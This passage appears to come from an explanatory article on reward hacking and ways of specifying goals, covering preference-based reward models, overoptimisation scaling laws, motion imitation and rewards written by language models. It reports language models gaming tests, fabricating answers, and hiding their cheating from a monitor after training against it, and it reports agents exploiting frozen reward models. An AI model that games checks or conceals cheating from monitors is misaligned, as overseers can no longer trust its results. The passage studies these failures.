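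There is also evidence that a model's understanding helps reduce gaming. Claude Opus 5.5 could report the faulty test only because it recognised that the test was wrong and that passing it wasn't the goal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to use a specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already gamed rarely. In the sales setting, gaming fell almost to zero. A developer must know about an exploit in advance to give such an instruction, but the instruction works only because the model understands it. In another setting, where one task file was empty, telling models to skip any task they couldn't do cut the rate of made-up answers to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

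People also understand what a task is for, and they seem to cheat less. METR paid human testers for high scores and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

So understanding seems to make good behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee it. Developers could try to prevent cheating by having one model judge whether another has cheated and subtracting reward when it has. The judge's verdict then becomes part of the proxy, and a model can get more reward by hiding its cheating than by stopping. METR cites OpenAI research in which strong training against a monitor led a model to hide its cheating. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code, so that training doesn't reward a model for avoiding detection.

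## Trials of other ways to state the goal

Some researchers have tried to avoid hand-written reward formulas by learning the reward from people's comparisons, having the agent copy recorded movements, or asking a language model to write the reward. Others keep the formula but treat it only as evidence of what the designer wants.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method that taught Hopper to backflip, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, runs three processes at once:

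1. The agent practises, and an ordinary learning algorithm changes its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good or says that they can't be compared.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model gives every step a number. To predict a choice, the program adds up the numbers over each clip and applies a formula, which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also use:

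probability of preferring clip A = e^(total of A) / (e^(total of A) + e^(total of B))

If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 73%. If the person picks B, training raises B's total relative to A's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71% and keeps all predictions away from 0% and 100%.

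The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding 5 to the reward for every step changes nothing if the clips are equally long. Such comparisons therefore can't show whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero, which matters a lot when an episode can end early.

The program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averages their predictions. It asks the person about the pairs that the three models disagree about most. This is a crude way to choose questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

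On eight standard simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the task's real reward. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the real reward did slightly better than those trained on the reward itself. The researchers suggest that the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward, which made learning easier.

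The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the game's score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The method also worked for behaviour that had no ready-made reward. Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train a car in the game Enduro to stay level with other cars.

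### Gaming a learned reward

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model was trained only on the agent's early play and had learned only part of the real reward.

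Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing finished reward models from successful training runs on nine Atari games and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

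They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. If people continue to be asked about clips, the exploit soon appears in them, a person marks it down, and the reward model learns to do the same. For language models, Wang and colleagues report that retraining reward models on new feedback slows the decline in quality, but each round helps less than the one before.

Continuing to ask a person for feedback works only if the person can see what is wrong. The robot that put its hand between the camera and an object appeared to be grasping the object, so evaluators would have kept approving its behaviour if asked again. OpenAI fixed this without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

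People can also mislead the agent by trying to help it. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then rewarded the exploring itself, and agents got stuck repeating useless movements. Partly for this reason, agents did clearly worse with human feedback than with automatic feedback in three of the games.

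A reward model can make this kind of error even when the answers it learns from follow the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one on 1,800 simulated comparisons in a version of the tomato-watering world, where the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. Attempts that visited more tomatoes usually won, so the model learned to reward every step into a tomato's cell. The agent then stayed in one such cell.

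### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a language model optimises a learned reward. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised the language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

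They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model and how much data it had. The α term gives the early gain, and the β term eventually turns it into a loss. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β. The following table illustrates the first formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

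| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a fit to results they had already seen. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. The usual KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

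*Direct alignment* methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they don't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the greatest achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

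√(the smaller of log M and K)

While K is below log M, further optimisation can still help. Above that point, the data limit improvement, and optimising further risks making the answers worse. The developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling K requires squaring that number.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule about data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The predicted curve fitted the peak scores closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The team used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer with only the proxy couldn't do.

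A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily make a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, while others answered immediately. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger model used as the gold standard. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered immediately produced better writers, according to the same gold-standard model.

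With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap of that size normally means the stronger side wins about 85% of the time. An untrained version of the same judge produced a writer that ended higher, at 542. The corresponding judge that answered immediately produced a writer whose rating peaked at 961.

The experiment shows that testing judges on a fixed set of examples can lead researchers to pick the wrong one, since training keeps producing stories unlike those in the test. It doesn't show that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold judge is also a poor substitute for readers, since it agreed with the votes of Reddit users on only 79% of the human stories. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

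### Copying recorded movement

An engineer with a recording of a good flip doesn't need to define one. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded or animated movements, including flips, spins and kicks. They explain that simple rewards, such as one for moving forward, often produce lopsided walks and flailing limbs. Engineers had added penalties for effort or hard impacts, but these took a lot of insight to design and often helped only modestly.

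Imitation still uses a written reward, but one that measures similarity to the recording. A typical term is:

weight × e^(−k × squared error)

The error might be the difference between the robot's joint angles and those in the recording at the same moment. The same few terms work for a dance or a flip, so the engineer only has to change the recording. Peng and colleagues also tell the agent how far through the movement it should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward for a single flip needs this information because it depends on what the agent has already done.

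The recording gives poses but not the forces that produce them, so the agent still has to learn by trial and error. For fast movements, it was also critical to start attempts at different points in the recording, so that the agent could practise landing before it could take off, and to end failed attempts early.

Researchers now use this approach on humanoid robots. In *Stubborn* (2026), a real Unitree G1 robot follows movements adapted from two libraries of recorded human motion. *UniLab* (2026) includes a simulated flip for the same type of robot, learned from a clip of a 360-degree turn. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), real bicycle-like robots perform front flips.

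Unlike a reward for the result, imitation requires that somebody can perform or animate the behaviour and that the robot's body is similar enough to copy it. Hopper has only one leg, for example, so nobody can record a person demonstrating its backflip. Ibarz and colleagues add that an agent trained only to imitate can't do much better than the person it copies.

The movement must also be physically possible for the robot. In training, the bicycle robot succeeded in 49% of episodes with the initial reference movement and 93% with a version refined by an earlier round of imitation. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) had a real humanoid copy people in AI-generated videos. The robot reproduced waving and reaching well but often failed to lift its leg for a step and frequently stumbled when turning. The paper suggests that the movements taken from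 the videos may have been inaccurate or impossible.

A tracking reward is harder to game than a reward for the result, because it specifies the whole movement at each moment. It can still give a lot of credit for a movement that is wrong in one important place. One term in *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) compares 23 joint angles with the reference. By its formula, a robot with one knee wrong by a full radian (57 degrees) and every other joint right would still get 61% of the reward for that term. Other terms, such as the one for body-part positions, would partly offset this.

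### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, language models have been able to write reward code from a description of the task. The early system Text2Reward wrote rewards for 17 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. On 13 of them, agents trained with these rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents trained with rewards written by experts. Text2Reward also taught simulated robots six new movements, including front flips and backflips by the Hopper robot, with success rates above 94%. A person can describe what went wrong, and the model then revises the code.

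Eureka, from the same year, automates the trial and error. GPT-4 writes several reward programs, the system trains an agent on each, and GPT-4 uses the results to write the next batch. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. However, Eureka needs a measure of success to choose the best program. A running robot's speed is easy to measure, but a person has to judge the elegance of a flip.

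Later systems still need help with acrobatic movements. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 frames from six videos of people failing at physical tasks, including a backflip. GPT-5 inferred what each person was trying to do, proposed three rewards for that task and estimated when the attempt went wrong. Idrees and Choi trained a simulated humanoid on each reward and kept the most successful one. They wrote the test of success by hand to avoid relying on GPT-5's own criteria.

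The chosen backflip reward has these terms:

| What earns reward | Weight | Can a robot standing in the landing area earn it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being near the landing area | 0.08 | Yes |
| Both feet on the ground, bearing weight | 0.30 | Yes |
| Pelvis at the right height for a landing | 0.18 | Yes |
| Moving and turning slowly | 0.30 | Yes |
| Being upright | 0.09 | Yes |
| Having been upside down | 0.05 | No |

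A robot that stands in the landing area can therefore earn up to 0.95 of the possible 1.00 per step. A flip adds 0.05 to every later step, which is worth at most 5 in total with the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. But during a flip the robot gives up the rewards for keeping its feet on the ground and moving slowly, which come to 0.60 per step. Losing them for ten steps, a third of a second, reduces the total by about 5.7. So the best policy under this reward is probably not to flip.

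This is an independent calculation from the printed weights, but it fits the results. Trained on this reward alone, the robot survived in 100% of trials but never completed a backflip. GPT-5's formula rewards the landing and gives almost nothing for rotation, whereas OpenAI's 2017 formula rewarded rotation and left out the landing. GPT-5's formula has much the same flaw as the rewards people designed for the hungry agent, because it scores how good each moment looks without accounting for how the scores add up.

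Idrees and Choi got much better results by having the robot first imitate the usable part of the failed attempt. The robot had failed completely at all six tasks with the written reward alone. With imitation, it succeeded in 41.7% of backflip trials, and its success rates on the other five tasks ranged from 56.3% for a handstand to 100% for walking along a log. The extra reward for following the person's movement probably made leaving the ground worthwhile for the robot.

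Hand-written rewards can work better when they divide the flip into stages, as Kim and colleagues did for their four-legged robot. Cao and colleagues report that their humanoid's staged backflip succeeded more than 90% of the time in training, although the robot learned less efficiently without the simulated helping force.

A model can also judge behaviour directly, by comparing images or checking an answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. This saves human time, but the agent then optimises a learned judge's score, with the same risk that Raychev and colleagues measured in story writing. Writing a rubric is also hard in some of the same ways as writing a reward, because somebody has to think of the criteria and decide how much each one matters.

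### Treating the written reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed *inverse reward design*. A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the agent should ask which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one:

probability of a true reward, given the proxy ∝ its probability beforehand × probability that the designer would write this proxy for it

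The method assumes that designers tend to write proxy rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment where they develop them. Suppose a robot's reward covers grass and dirt but gives lava 0 because the designer's test maps contained no lava. The designer would have been just as likely to write this proxy if lava's true value were −100 as if it were 0. If the robot assigned those two values equal probability beforehand, it still does, so crossing lava has an average value of −50. An agent that took the proxy literally would cross the lava to save 4 points, but this robot goes around it.

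This method helps in situations the designer never considered. It offers less protection if the reward already fails in the setting where the designer developed it, as the boat-race reward did, because the method relies on the reward working there.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' *preference-based reward repair*, from October 2025, doesn't need that assumption. It keeps the proxy and learns a correction:

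repaired reward = written proxy + learned correction

In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. The program is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the comparisons agree with the original proxy. Where they disagree, it is designed to favour lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one.

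The reason for lowering rewards is easiest to see with four options:

| Option | Written proxy | True reward | After one comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | Below 3 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C (reference policy) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The agent starts with A. A person prefers C to A, so the program lowers A's proxy reward below C's, and the agent next chooses B, which is the best option. If the program had instead raised C's proxy reward above 10, the agent would have kept choosing C. The repair can also stop too early. If B were better than C but not the best option, the comparisons would agree with the proxy and the program would leave it unchanged.

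Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, using the true reward to simulate the comparisons. The method matched or beat every rival, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. After two rounds it was well ahead on every task except traffic. A round took 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks but 6,241 for the pandemic task, so the method could still need a lot of human work.

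The repaired rewards weren't completely safe either. New agents trained on the repaired insulin reward did well at first, but their results got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair. The method also needs a proxy that contains some useful information. When the researchers started from a random reward in the tomato world, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance.

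Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, leaves the reward as it is but makes the agent distrust it where it is uncertain. The agent has several estimates of each action's value and several annotators' opinions of its reward. It chooses actions by this score:

score = average estimated value / (1 + λ × (α × disagreement among estimates + β × disagreement among annotators))

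The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is, while α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement. If λ is 1 and the weighted disagreements add up to 1, an action with an estimated value of 12 gets a score of 6, so the agent would prefer an action that is certain to be worth 10.

In a ten-by-ten grid, the goal was worth 10 points and the agent could collect 4 points by entering any of three traps. During the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent entered traps about 4,290 times, while the cautious agent entered them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. In another comparison on a grid of the same size, the figures were 141 and 10. The three annotators were simulated.

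The cautious agent's average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha describes this drop as intentional, because the high reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal would have earned 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent avoided the traps but seldom reached the goal.

The formula also works only for positive values. An action with an estimated value of −10 would get a score of −5 if the disagreements added up to 1, so the agent would prefer an uncertain loss to a certain loss of the same size. The method also can't detect a wrong reward when there is no disagreement about it. In the tomato world, annotators who saw only what the agent saw from under the bucket would all agree that the tomatoes were wet.
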